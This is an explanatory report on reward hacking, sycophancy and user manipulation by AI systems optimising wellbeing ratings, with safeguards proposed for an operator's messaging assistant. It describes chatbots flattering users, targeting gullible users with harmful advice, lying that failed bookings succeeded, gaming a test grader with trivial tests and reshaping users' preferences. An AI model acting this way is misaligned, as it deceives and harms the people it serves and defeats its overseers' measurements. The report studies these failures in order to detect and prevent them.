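Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked what would make a proxy safe however hard an agent optimised it. They call a proxy *unhackable* if there are no two policies, π and π′, for which

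proxy(π) < proxy(π′) and true value(π) > true value(π′)

A proxy is unhackable if moving to a policy with a higher proxy score never lowers the true value. Suppose a homeowner cares equally about having a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen. A cleaning robot's reward is unhackable if it counts the attic and the bedroom, but hackable if it counts only the attic. In the second case, cleaning only the attic would score higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the homeowner would prefer the two clean rooms.

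Even a proxy that ranks every individual action correctly can be hackable. Suppose a call with a counsellor raises both wellbeing and the rating by 3, a breathing exercise raises wellbeing by 1 and the rating by 2, and doing nothing changes neither. The rating puts these options in the right order. But the assistant could toss a coin for each user, arranging a call on heads and doing nothing on tails, which would raise both wellbeing and the rating by 1.5 on average. This is better for wellbeing than giving everyone the exercise (1.5 against 1) but worse for the rating (1.5 against 2).

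To rule out every such case, the gaps between ratings would have to be exactly proportional to the gaps in wellbeing. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can mix its actions in any proportion, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does, or if it is useless because it gives every policy the same score. The same holds when considering only policies that score nearly as high as possible. But with a finite list of policies, some informative proxy is always unhackable. The counselling example becomes safe if the operator forbids the coin toss.

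Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts against a proxy if some policy might do great good but score low, even if no optimiser is likely to find that policy. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy also may not lead to hacking in practice. The definition in *Correlated Proxies* is easier to satisfy because it requires only that the optimised agent do no worse than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a proxy corrected by its method meets this weaker standard.

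### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how a true score changes as a model optimises a proxy. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised GPT-3-series language models against the smaller reward models. The smaller models' scores for the output kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell.

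When a language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, they found that

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The early benefit depends on α and the later damage on β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 answers, and returns to zero at d = 4, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 24 million.

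Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to data with up to 1,000 answers and correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Optimising against larger reward models did less damage. They attributed the damage mainly to extremal failure, because regressional failure alone would have let the true score keep rising. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

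These results are now mostly of historical interest because the language models are several generations old, the "true" score came from another model, and Gao and colleagues thought their systems too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Later work has tried to explain when the true score falls. Kwa and colleagues conclude that this depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed, and that the penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour can't by itself explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked so well.

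Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. Gao and colleagues could locate it only because they had the true score for every answer, which the assistant's operator lacks. Maier and colleagues also treat harmful overoptimisation as the plausible default. That claim is harder to accept, because not knowing how a proxy differs from its target isn't evidence that the difference is harmful. It is still a good reason to stop optimising early.

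### A theorem about catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, imperfect objective tends to cause catastrophe. The paper counts a result as catastrophic if its expected value is below a chosen threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is an agent that knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes. This agent is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The lower baseline is an extremely capable agent that pursues a randomly chosen goal, which is much worse because it rearranges the world to suit that goal.

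The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The designer sets the objective once, before the agent learns about its environment, and the objective scores only outcomes, not actions.
- The agent knows how its environment works and finds the policy with the highest expected score.
- The value of each outcome is an independent draw from the same distribution, so knowing that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other.
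- Which outcomes the agent can reach has nothing to do with how good they are.

Under these assumptions, an objective can avoid catastrophe only if

bits of information about the designer's preferences ≥ D ÷ p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the easiest outcome. D is larger when pursuing a random goal would give worse results. On a scale where 1 is the best possible value, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a random goal yields about 0.001. Then

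D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.001) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.999) ≈ 4 bits

If p is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit. If each of the assistant's 2,000 users made one such choice a day, collecting 4 billion bits would take about 5,500 years.

The number is so large because any one safe outcome will probably be out of the agent's reach. The designer therefore has to keep specifying safe outcomes until the list contains one that the agent can attain. The expected length of the list is about 1 ÷ p.

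Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' law. For any limit on how much information a proxy can contain, there is a proxy within that limit that beats the harmless baseline when optimised by some limited amount. The proof requires only that some policies that look equally good to an uninformed agent are better than others. Similarly, in the loophole example, keeping the top 1% of styles did a lot of good, while keeping the top 0.1% did none. The law shows that a suitable amount of optimisation exists, but gives an operator no way to find it.

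The independence assumption is the most doubtful. If a man would hate to lose touch with his brother, he would probably hate to lose touch with his sister too, and a model that has read millions of people's accounts of their lives can infer this without asking. Marklund and colleagues respond with a second theorem, which assumes the agent can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. The formula is the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching a group.

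They argue that p stays tiny because similar outcomes are about equally attainable. This is plausible for groups of nearly identical histories, but much less so for a broad group such as "the user sleeps well this week", which covers countless histories. An agent may have many ways to reach that group even if it could almost never produce one particular history. If p were 0.5, the same calculation would require only 8 bits.

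### How fragile is value?

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) drop the independence assumption and ask whether a disastrous proxy could pass a demanding test of similarity to human values. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, with four possible outcomes. It values three of them exactly as people do but gives the top score to the fourth, a crash. In a continuous world, such a proxy exists for any test that allows some disagreement, however strict the test is. They construct one by copying human values almost everywhere and adding a very narrow spike at the worst possible state.

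Optimising a proxy can lose the target even when the proxy includes everything people care about. An earlier model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that leaving out one valued attribute can be disastrous. According to Cross and colleagues, Neth (2026) objected that this model did not cover simplified proxies that still respond to every attribute. Cross and colleagues studied such proxies and found that getting the trade-offs wrong can be enough to cause serious losses. For example, an assistant that values both calm and friendship, but gives calm too much weight, might fill all of a woman's evenings with calming exercises. Optimising this proxy does guarantee that no other available outcome would give her more calm without less friendship, or more friendship without less calm.

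These results show that disastrous proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their spike as not particularly natural. Marklund and colleagues conclude that every proxy with too little information fails, which is a stronger result but requires much stronger assumptions.

Some conditions also make a proxy more reliable. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if true values have a heavier tail than errors, the correlation between the proxy and the true values approaches 1 among the top scorers. This could apply when an agent chooses among very different kinds of help. A few, such as treating an undiagnosed thyroid disease that has been causing someone's depression, might do a hundred times as much good as the rest, in which case the highest scores would mostly reflect real benefit. The result is less likely to apply when the agent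 chooses how to word a message, because the true differences between wordings are small.

### Which premises a real service meets

| Premise | What it supports | Does the messaging assistant meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The objective never changes | Catastrophe theorem | Partly: the rating may stay the same for months, but the operator can revise it |
| Only outcomes count | Catastrophe theorem | Not if the operator also forbids certain means |
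| The agent finds the best policy for its score | Catastrophe theorem | No: ratings are noisy and trials are slow |
| The value of one outcome reveals nothing about others | Catastrophe theorem | No: most people's likes and fears form patterns |
| Errors are unrelated to true gains | Rising true gains under selection | No: flattery takes the place of help |
| Large errors are very rare | Rising true gains under selection | Doubtful: a polite or hurried answer can easily be off by more than the assistant's whole effect of 0.6 points |

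Therefore, neither the catastrophe theorem nor the reassuring results apply to the assistant. Marklund and colleagues point out that today's AI systems mostly stop training early and run with fixed parameters, so they do not explicitly maximise anything during use. An operator that keeps tuning its assistant on users' ratings comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions.

The assistant also changes the people who rate it, which most of this theory leaves out. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user who gradually comes to want whatever an algorithm recommends. Their measure of satisfaction was based on the user's true underlying taste but underestimated how addictive the recommendations were. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986. The highest true score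 was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this simple simulation as strong evidence about real services. But an assistant that talks to lonely people every evening could plausibly have a similar effect, and tests on old data would not detect it.

The loss in the three-action example requires only that some action raises the rating more than real help does and that the agent finds it, so it can happen without superintelligence or a strange objective. If one message style in 1,000 has this effect, an assistant that tests ten styles has about a 1% chance of finding one, rising to 99% if it tests 5,000.

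## How wellbeing measures are gamed in practice

An agent can raise its ratings without helping anyone if it flatters its users, singles out the ones who are easiest to please, changes what people want, or changes whose answers count. Widely used products have already flattered their users, and experiments have measured some of the effects of flattery on people. The evidence that a model will target susceptible users comes mainly from simulations, and much of the work on changed preferences is theoretical.

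### Pleasing the rater

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, over about a week in December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude models read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest, from none to severe, for the risk that users would come away with false beliefs, hand their moral judgements to the AI or let it make personal decisions for them. In severe cases, Claude agreed that ordinary coincidences proved a conspiracy against the user, or wrote a user's romantic messages in full and said when to send them.

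The most common severe problem was a severe risk of false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. A moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. These figures are rough. The stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The ratings also mostly describe potential for harm, not harm that occurred.

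To find out whether users liked such conversations, the researchers classified more than 500,000 others that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher thumbs-up rate than average, for all three kinds of risk and in every subject area. Tuning Claude on these ratings could therefore produce more of these conversations. But users choose whether to rate, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

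Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, a reward model that imitates human preferences. They used 360 invented prompts designed to elicit answers in which a chatbot takes over the user's judgement. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers barely changed the rate of these answers. Unlike users, who appeared to prefer such answers, the preference model did not favour them, but it did not filter them out either.

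OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding *sycophancy* (excessive agreement and flattery) in check. It calls this an early assessment, so the ratings may not have been the main cause.

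OpenAI's tests before the launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version of GPT-4o liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched on the strength of the good results. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It now says it will block a launch on this kind of qualitative evidence even when the user tests look good.

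Many things changed at once in that update, so it can't show what flattery alone does. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of flattery in three experiments with 2,405 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, people whose AI took their side were 1.04 points more convinced that they had been right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship than those whose AI disapproved. They also rated its answers about half a point higher and were more likely to want to use it again. Sycophancy reduced willingness to repair the relationship by 21% and 28% in the two experiments with imagined conflicts, compared with 10% in the one with real conflicts.

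The comparison AI was critical, so its criticism may have caused part of these differences. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial that randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a challenging one, a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides, or none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal problems, mostly about things it might be unwise to do. People with the sycophantic AI found the conversations more helpful and felt better right after them, but over the three weeks their emotional wellbeing was no different from that of people with the other AIs. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6%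 chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful.

An operator that watched only ratings and return visits would see a clear success in these experiments. To detect the flattery, it could follow up on an outcome that flattery alone can't produce, such as whether a user who had quarrelled with her sister is speaking to her again. A quicker check is to give the assistant cases in which the user is in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members had judged the writer to be at fault. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of these cases.

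An agent can drift this way without any retraining. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) describes simulations in which a GPT-4 agent revised its social media posts over several rounds of feedback, and the posts became more engaging but also more toxic. Telling the agent to avoid toxic posts did not prevent this. The effect was worse in the larger Claude 3 models than in the smaller ones. These models are old, but the result suggests that operators should also monitor an assistant that remembers which of its messages earned good ratings, even if its underlying model never changes.

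### Targeting those who are easiest to please

Flattering everyone works poorly if most people dislike it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a chatbot would learn to be selective about whom it flatters. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, talk to users simulated by another model, which also supplied the feedback. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards replies that got a thumbs up and away from those that got a thumbs down.

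In the therapy setting, users described a temptation such as drugs or violence. The researchers designed some "gameable" users, who rewarded replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour and whose backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other users rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while still giving everyone else sound advice. It also learned this when the gameable users' backgrounds did not describe them as gullible, so it could evidently use other cues.

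The attempted remedies had mixed results:

- **More safety training.** Mixing in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It did improve the chatbot's scores on public safety tests.
- **Filtering.** A second model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot trained on them. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well everywhere. In a booking task, the unfiltered chatbot had learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through. With the filter it stopped lying, and instead talked customers out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.
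- **Public benchmarks.** Tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between the original chatbot and the one that had learned to target the 2%.

The chatbot's written reasoning could also have falsely reassured a reader, because it nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward bad advice. The study therefore shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how many real people are like them. It used small models from 2024, though the harmful behaviour also appeared in a second model family, including a version about three times as large.

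Later work offers only indirect evidence about real users. Sharma and colleagues found that the risks they measured in the Claude conversations were more common when users seemed vulnerable. This could be because Claude treated vulnerable people differently or because they asked for more reassurance. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of its users sometimes made sycophancy worse, but said it had no evidence of a broad effect. In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues found that the harm was not concentrated in any type of person they examined, so the susceptible group may be far larger than 2%. But both studies fixed the AI's style in advance, so they could not show whether a model would flatter some users more than others.

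For the messaging assistant, 2% would be 40 of its 2,000 users. Suppose it encourages those 40 to drink, and their distress ratings fall by 3 points while their real distress rises by 2. The mean rating falls by 40 × 3 ÷ 2,000 = 0.06 points, and real mean distress rises by 0.04. Both changes are smaller than the standard error of 0.09 in the invented trial, so neither would be distinguishable from chance variation.

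In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) propose a way of accounting for AI's effects in which gains for most people can't offset unacceptable losses for one group. Nobody has yet tested this proposal in the field. It would help here only if the operator knew which group to examine, and the assistant might be sorting people by cues the operator has never recorded.

A better check is to send the assistant the same message from two invented users who differ only in background and compare the replies, which is how Williams and colleagues exposed the difference. Staff can also read real conversations, but in a random sample of 100, about two would come from the 40 users, and there is a 13% chance that none would. It would be more efficient to sample highly rated conversations in which someone mentions drinking, self-harm or having nobody else to talk to.

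### Changing the person who rates

Suppose a woman sees her friends one evening a week and would like to see them on four. If her dissatisfaction is the gap between the evenings she wants and the evenings she has, it is 3. The assistant could help her arrange a second evening, which would cut it to 2. Or it could persuade her over several weeks that people her age don't really need friends, until she wants only one evening. Her dissatisfaction would then be zero, although she would still see her friends only once a week.

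This could be a real change in how she feels, not just in how she reports it, so even a perfectly accurate rating would miss the problem. Someone who thinks only felt experience matters might see no problem, at least until she misses her friends. Everyone else has to decide which version of her should judge whether she is better off.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, formalise the question. Most training methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function, which says how good each outcome is for them. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on θ, the person's state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. If the person judges each moment as it happens, the agent maximises

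total = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the situation at time t, aₜ is the agent's action, and θₜ is the person's state of mind. Because the action can affect θₜ₊₁ as well as sₜ₊₁, the agent can increase the total by changing the person's state of mind so that they rate the same situation more highly.

This can improve the assistant's score in the long run even if it worsens it at first. Suppose persuading the woman upsets her, adding 6 points of dissatisfaction in total, and afterwards leaves her 2 points less dissatisfied each week than real help would. After three weeks, the two approaches are level, and from then on persuasion scores better. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for people with two possible states of mind and no way back to the first. If the changed person would keep giving higher average scores than the unchanged person ever could, then changing them is the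 highest-scoring policy over a long enough period. Judging the agent over shorter periods can remove this incentive, but it encourages tricks whose bad effects come later, such as clickbait.

They compare eight answers to the question of who should judge, and find a weakness in each:

| Who judges | What can go wrong with the messaging assistant |
| --- | --- |
| The user at each moment | It gains by making her easier to please |
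| The user at the end, looking back | Anything that wins her final approval counts, including manipulation |
| The user as she was at enrolment | It may hold her to beliefs she would have outgrown |
| The user as she would have become without it | It can't help her to want better things than she would have wanted anyway |
| The user at each moment, if it leaves her development unchanged | It may be able to do almost nothing |
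| The user now, ignoring the future | It can still flatter her, and it can't plan ahead |
| One chosen version of the user, such as her calmest self | Somebody has to decide which version is right |
| Every possible version, each of which must prefer it to no assistant | Sometimes only doing nothing passes |

An agent that judges outcomes by what a person's original self would have wanted can still change that person. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant loyal to that ambition pushes him into a poet's life. He hates it, but the assistant keeps him there because his earlier self would have wanted it.

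Good therapy also changes what people want. A man who is afraid to leave his house may come to enjoy going out, which is why he sought help. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and note that influence may be the main benefit of a therapy chatbot. They also show that the same mathematical model can describe influence that seems sinister or welcome, depending on the situation it is taken to represent, so an agent can't tell the two apart from the scores alone.

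The last row of the table is the most promising test. Carroll and colleagues call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if

expected value with the policy ≥ expected value with no action, for every reachable θ

The test requires every version of the person, before and after the intervention, to approve of it. Treating the frightened man passes, because he would prefer treatment both before and after it. The intervention that left the woman no longer wanting friends fails, because she would have been appalled by that result when she enrolled. But the test can also reject good help. A heavy drinker who saw nothing wrong with his drinking when he enrolled would have refused help, even though he may later be grateful that someone changed his mind. Similarly, a man who has come to believe in a conspiracy can block any attempt to talk him out of it.

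In a looser version, an operator could ask people at enrolment which changes they would welcome, tell them how the assistant tries to bring those changes about, and ask for their verdict some weeks after they stop using the assistant. Most good therapy should pass this test. A thoroughly persuaded person might still approve, so staff should also compare her life with what she said she wanted at enrolment.

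The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found some evidence of such changes in real people. People with the sycophantic AI ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent just as much time with others. They also felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people they knew, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 for the neutral AI. Statistically, this smaller gap accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The AI seems to have raised the standard by which people judged their friends. An operator would see only that users felt better understood by the AI every week. To detect the lower satisfaction, it would have to ask users about the rest of their lives and compare their answers with those of people using a less flattering version.

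In the Claude data, conversations with signs that users had adopted a false belief with Claude's encouragement got more thumbs up than average. Conversations with signs that users had acted against their own values got far fewer, probably because those signs often included regret. Ratings seem to reveal this kind of harm mainly when the user has noticed it.

Dependence can also distort ratings, because someone who can't get through an evening without the assistant may sincerely give it the highest score. The year-long experiment that gradually withdraws the assistant from half of its users would detect this.

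### Changing who is counted

An agent can also improve its average by turning people away, without helping anyone more. Suppose 400 of 2,000 applicants start with a distress score of 9 and don't improve, while the other 1,600 start at 6.5 and improve by 1.5 points. The average improvement is 1.2 points, and the group finishes at 5.8. If the agent turns away the 400, perhaps because their cases seem "too complex", the average improvement rises to 1.5 and the final mean drops to 5.0. A randomised trial among those it accepted would not expose this, since it would correctly measure the effect on the easier cases.

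Williams and colleagues trained a booking chatbot in simulation. It could not complete the booking, so it discouraged the customer from travelling, and a customer who no longer wants to travel doesn't complain that the booking failed. A support assistant might similarly learn to steer people away from problems it handles badly, such as debt, and towards ones it handles well.

In deployment, people often drop out of the data without anyone removing them. Sharma and colleagues treat their estimates of actual harm as a lower bound because a user who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote may never return to say so. In Zhang and colleagues' year-long survey of Character.AI users, 108 of the 439 people who answered the second survey had stopped using the platform. Those who had chatted more intensively at the start were more likely to have stayed, and the odds nearly doubled with each unit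 on the intensity scale. A satisfaction survey inside the app would have missed the 108 who left, about a quarter of the group, and overrepresented the heaviest users. This could make the app look better or worse than it is, depending on why people left.

The operator can look for the problem by counting everyone from first contact. If 2,000 people apply, the assistant accepts 1,600, asks 1,400 of them for a rating and hears from 1,000, then the weekly mean covers only half of those who wanted help. At each stage, the operator should record who made the cut and how distressed the people lost were. It can also compare losses between versions of the assistant, as Ibrahim and colleagues did for their groups. About 16% of the people assigned to an AI did not finish all 12 sessions, and dropout did not differ significantly between conditions. If one version of the messaging assistant lost twice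 as many of its unhappiest users as another, its better average could reflect those losses rather than any reduction in suffering.

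## Protecting the measure from the agent that uses it

Counting every user from first contact would reveal whether an assistant loses its unhappiest users, but not whether it flatters the users who stay. An operator can't list every trick for raising a rating in advance, so it also needs safeguards that work against unforeseen ones. It can collect evidence that the assistant has no reason to distort, limit how strongly the assistant optimizes the rating, and reduce what the assistant gains by influencing people.

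### Outcomes the agent never trains on

The operator should first choose an outcome that nobody uses to train or tune the assistant, and have an independent evaluator measure it. A trick that raises the rating without helping anyone will then usually make the rating diverge from that outcome.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) produced such a gap with a language model that wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A grader rewarded correct tests but did not check whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model to maximise its total reward over a task, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. Its reward rose, and the training would have looked successful if the researchers had not also checked its programs against a separate set of good tests not used in training,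 on which they did badly.

An outcome loses this protection once the operator uses it to choose between versions. If the evaluator interviews users and the operator keeps whichever version scores best, the operator is selecting for luck and for whatever pleases interviewers. The operator should use the interviews only to pass or fail a version, and the evaluator should interview new users each time.

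The next safeguard is to use several measures that would fail in different ways. In the earlier example, one message style in 1,000 had a loophole that inflated the rating. Suppose one in 1,000 also inflates a record of users' sleep, and the two flaws are unrelated. An assistant that tries 5,000 styles has a 99% chance of finding one that inflates the rating, but only a 0.5% chance of finding one that inflates both. But flaws are often related. Flattery could improve a rating, a questionnaire and an interview, because all three depend on what the user says. At least one measure should therefore not depend on what the user says.

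Each measure should have its own pass mark. If the operator averages three measures, a rise of 2 points on one can hide a loss of 0.5 points on each of the other two. But with separate pass marks, the operator will also reject more good changes. If a good change has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it will pass all three only 51% of the time.

The operator also needs a comparison group after launch, because the original trial goes out of date. If 2,000 people apply each year, a lottery could give 400 of them usual care for eight weeks before they get the assistant. In the invented table of comparison groups, the assistant beat usual care by 0.4 points, so those people would miss a total of 400 × 0.4 = 160 points of relief in week eight. Nobody in crisis should enter the lottery. If the operator decides even a short wait is unfair, it can give the 400 an older version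 that passed a full trial. Comparing the two versions would show whether the assistant has got worse, but not whether either is still better than no assistant.

### Asking again later

People can also say later whether they endorse how the assistant helped them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much a delay changes the answer. They trained one shopping chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the rater saw a simulated outcome of the purchase. A language model gave these ratings. Then 200 people each used one of the chatbots to choose products.

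| Chatbot trained on | Rating straight away (out of 5) | Rating after learning the outcome | Share who regretted the choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The chatbots scored almost the same in the first set of ratings. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did.

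A woman who takes the assistant's advice about her marriage may not know for years whether it was good. Users may also approve of the assistant's influence because it has thoroughly persuaded them. The evaluator should therefore ask about particular events as well as overall approval, and should include people who have stopped using the assistant.

Farquhar and colleagues argue against training on hindsight, because an agent rewarded for outcomes can learn a series of steps that produces good-looking outcomes by bad means. Liang and colleagues in effect argue that immediate approval is worse, because the agent can win it by inflating people's expectations. Both concerns are reasonable, and an operator can respect both by using delayed endorsement to audit the agent but not to train it.

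### An audit of the messaging assistant

Once a year, an outside evaluator could run the following audit:

1. The evaluator draws names at random from everyone who entered the lottery eight weeks earlier, in both groups, including people who have stopped using the assistant.
2. Interviewers who don't know who has the assistant phone them, ask the same questions about the past week and score their distress from 0 to 10.
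3. After each call, the interviewer guesses the person's group. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the interviews were not really blind.
4. An analyst compares the groups by a method fixed beforehand.

Suppose the audit should have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 points at the usual 5% level, and that scores have a standard deviation of 2. Then

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² ÷ 0.5² = 251

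With 100 people per group, the standard error would be 0.28 and the audit would detect the difference only 42% of the time. An operator could easily mistake a failure to detect it for proof that the assistant had stopped working. If 70% of people agree to an interview, the evaluator has to approach about 359 in each group, so the lottery needs roughly 400. Detecting a difference of 0.3 points, the operator's minimum for continuing, would take about 700 interviews per group.

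Suppose the weekly ratings still show an effect of −0.6, while the interviews show −0.1, with an interval from −0.45 to +0.25. The analyst can't tell from the interviews alone whether the assistant meets the minimum. But each interviewee also gave a rating that week, so the analyst can compare the two scores for the same person. If the scores have a correlation of 0.7, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 2 × √(2 × 0.3) = 1.55, and the difference between the groups' average gaps has a standard error of 0.14. Here that difference is 0.5 points, with the ratings showing a larger benefit than the interviews. That is 3.6 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

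The operator should stop tuning on the rating at once and return to the last version that passed an audit. It can keep the service running while it investigates, unless there are signs of harm. The evaluator should check that the interviews can detect real distress, for example by seeing whether people who have just lost a job score higher. If the interviews can, staff should read the messages sent to the people with the largest gaps between rating and interview score, and change who asks for the rating and when. A second audit with about 700 people per group would show whether the assistant is still worth running. Training the assistant on the interview scores would leave the next audit without an independent measure.

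### Stopping early and staying close to a trusted policy

The assistant may send hundreds of thousands of messages between audits, so the operator also has to limit how hard it optimises the rating. One way is to stop tuning early. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a rule for when to stop. They treat the proxy and the true goal as directions in a space of possible behaviour, and measure their disagreement by the angle between them. At first, moving in the proxy's direction also serves the goal. Then the agent reaches the limits of what it can do and has to turn along them, which can take it away from the goal. If the angle is at most θ, the agent should stop when

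proxy gain per unit of change in behaviour < sin θ × gain from moving straight in the proxy's direction

For an angle of 30°, sin θ is 0.5, so the agent stops once the proxy is rising at less than half its fastest rate.

In small simulated worlds, optimising the proxy made the true score rise and then fall in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the kind of world. It lost this much because it guards against every goal within the angle, and scores on most of those goals would have kept improving. The operator would also have to estimate the angle, perhaps from audits, and too small an estimate can leave the operator with no protection.

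Another approach is to penalise the assistant for departing from a trusted policy, such as the way it behaved when it passed its trial. *Correlated Proxies* proves a lower limit on the true gain from doing so:

true gain ÷ σ_true ≥ (1 ÷ r) × [proxy gain ÷ σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The σ's are the standard deviations of the true and proxy scores under the trusted policy, and r is the correlation between them. χ² measures how far the new behaviour has moved from that policy. For a choice among a few actions, it is the sum of (new share)² ÷ (old share), minus 1, so it grows very fast when the agent starts to often take an action that used to be rare.

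In the earlier 100 replies, for example, the trusted policy gave real help 60 times, changed nothing 35 times, flattered 4 times and discouraged a complaint once. The correlation was 0.72. Maximising the right-hand side amounts to maximising the rating minus 0.36 × √χ².

| Policy | Rating | Penalty | Rating minus penalty | True change in wellbeing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted mixture | 0.68 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
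| Always help | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Always flatter | 1.50 | 1.76 | −0.26 | 0 |
| Always discourage complaints | 2.00 | 3.58 | −1.58 | −0.50 |

The penalty reverses the ranking because discouraging complaints was so rare before, but some bad replies remain. The mixture with the highest penalised score is about 86% help, 10% flattery and 4% discouraging complaints. Wellbeing rises from 0.60 to 0.84, but the assistant flatters people more than twice as often as before.

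In a simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin, and an agent trained on it without the penalty had a true score of about −599,000, far below the trusted policy's −73,000. With the penalty, the agent scored about −48,000, close to the −43,000 of an agent trained on the true goal. In a simulated pandemic, the best penalty achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement. These results used the penalty strength that gave the best true score, but an operator would not be able to see that score.

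Developers of language models usually penalise changes in what the model does at each step. This didn't help in the insulin simulation, because giving slightly less insulin each time looked like a small change but eventually left patients with dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in the states patients ended up in worked much better. An assistant could likewise send messages that each look ordinary while a user gradually stops seeing her friends, so the operator should compare both the assistant's wording and users' lives with those under the trusted version.

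### Choosing at random from the better options

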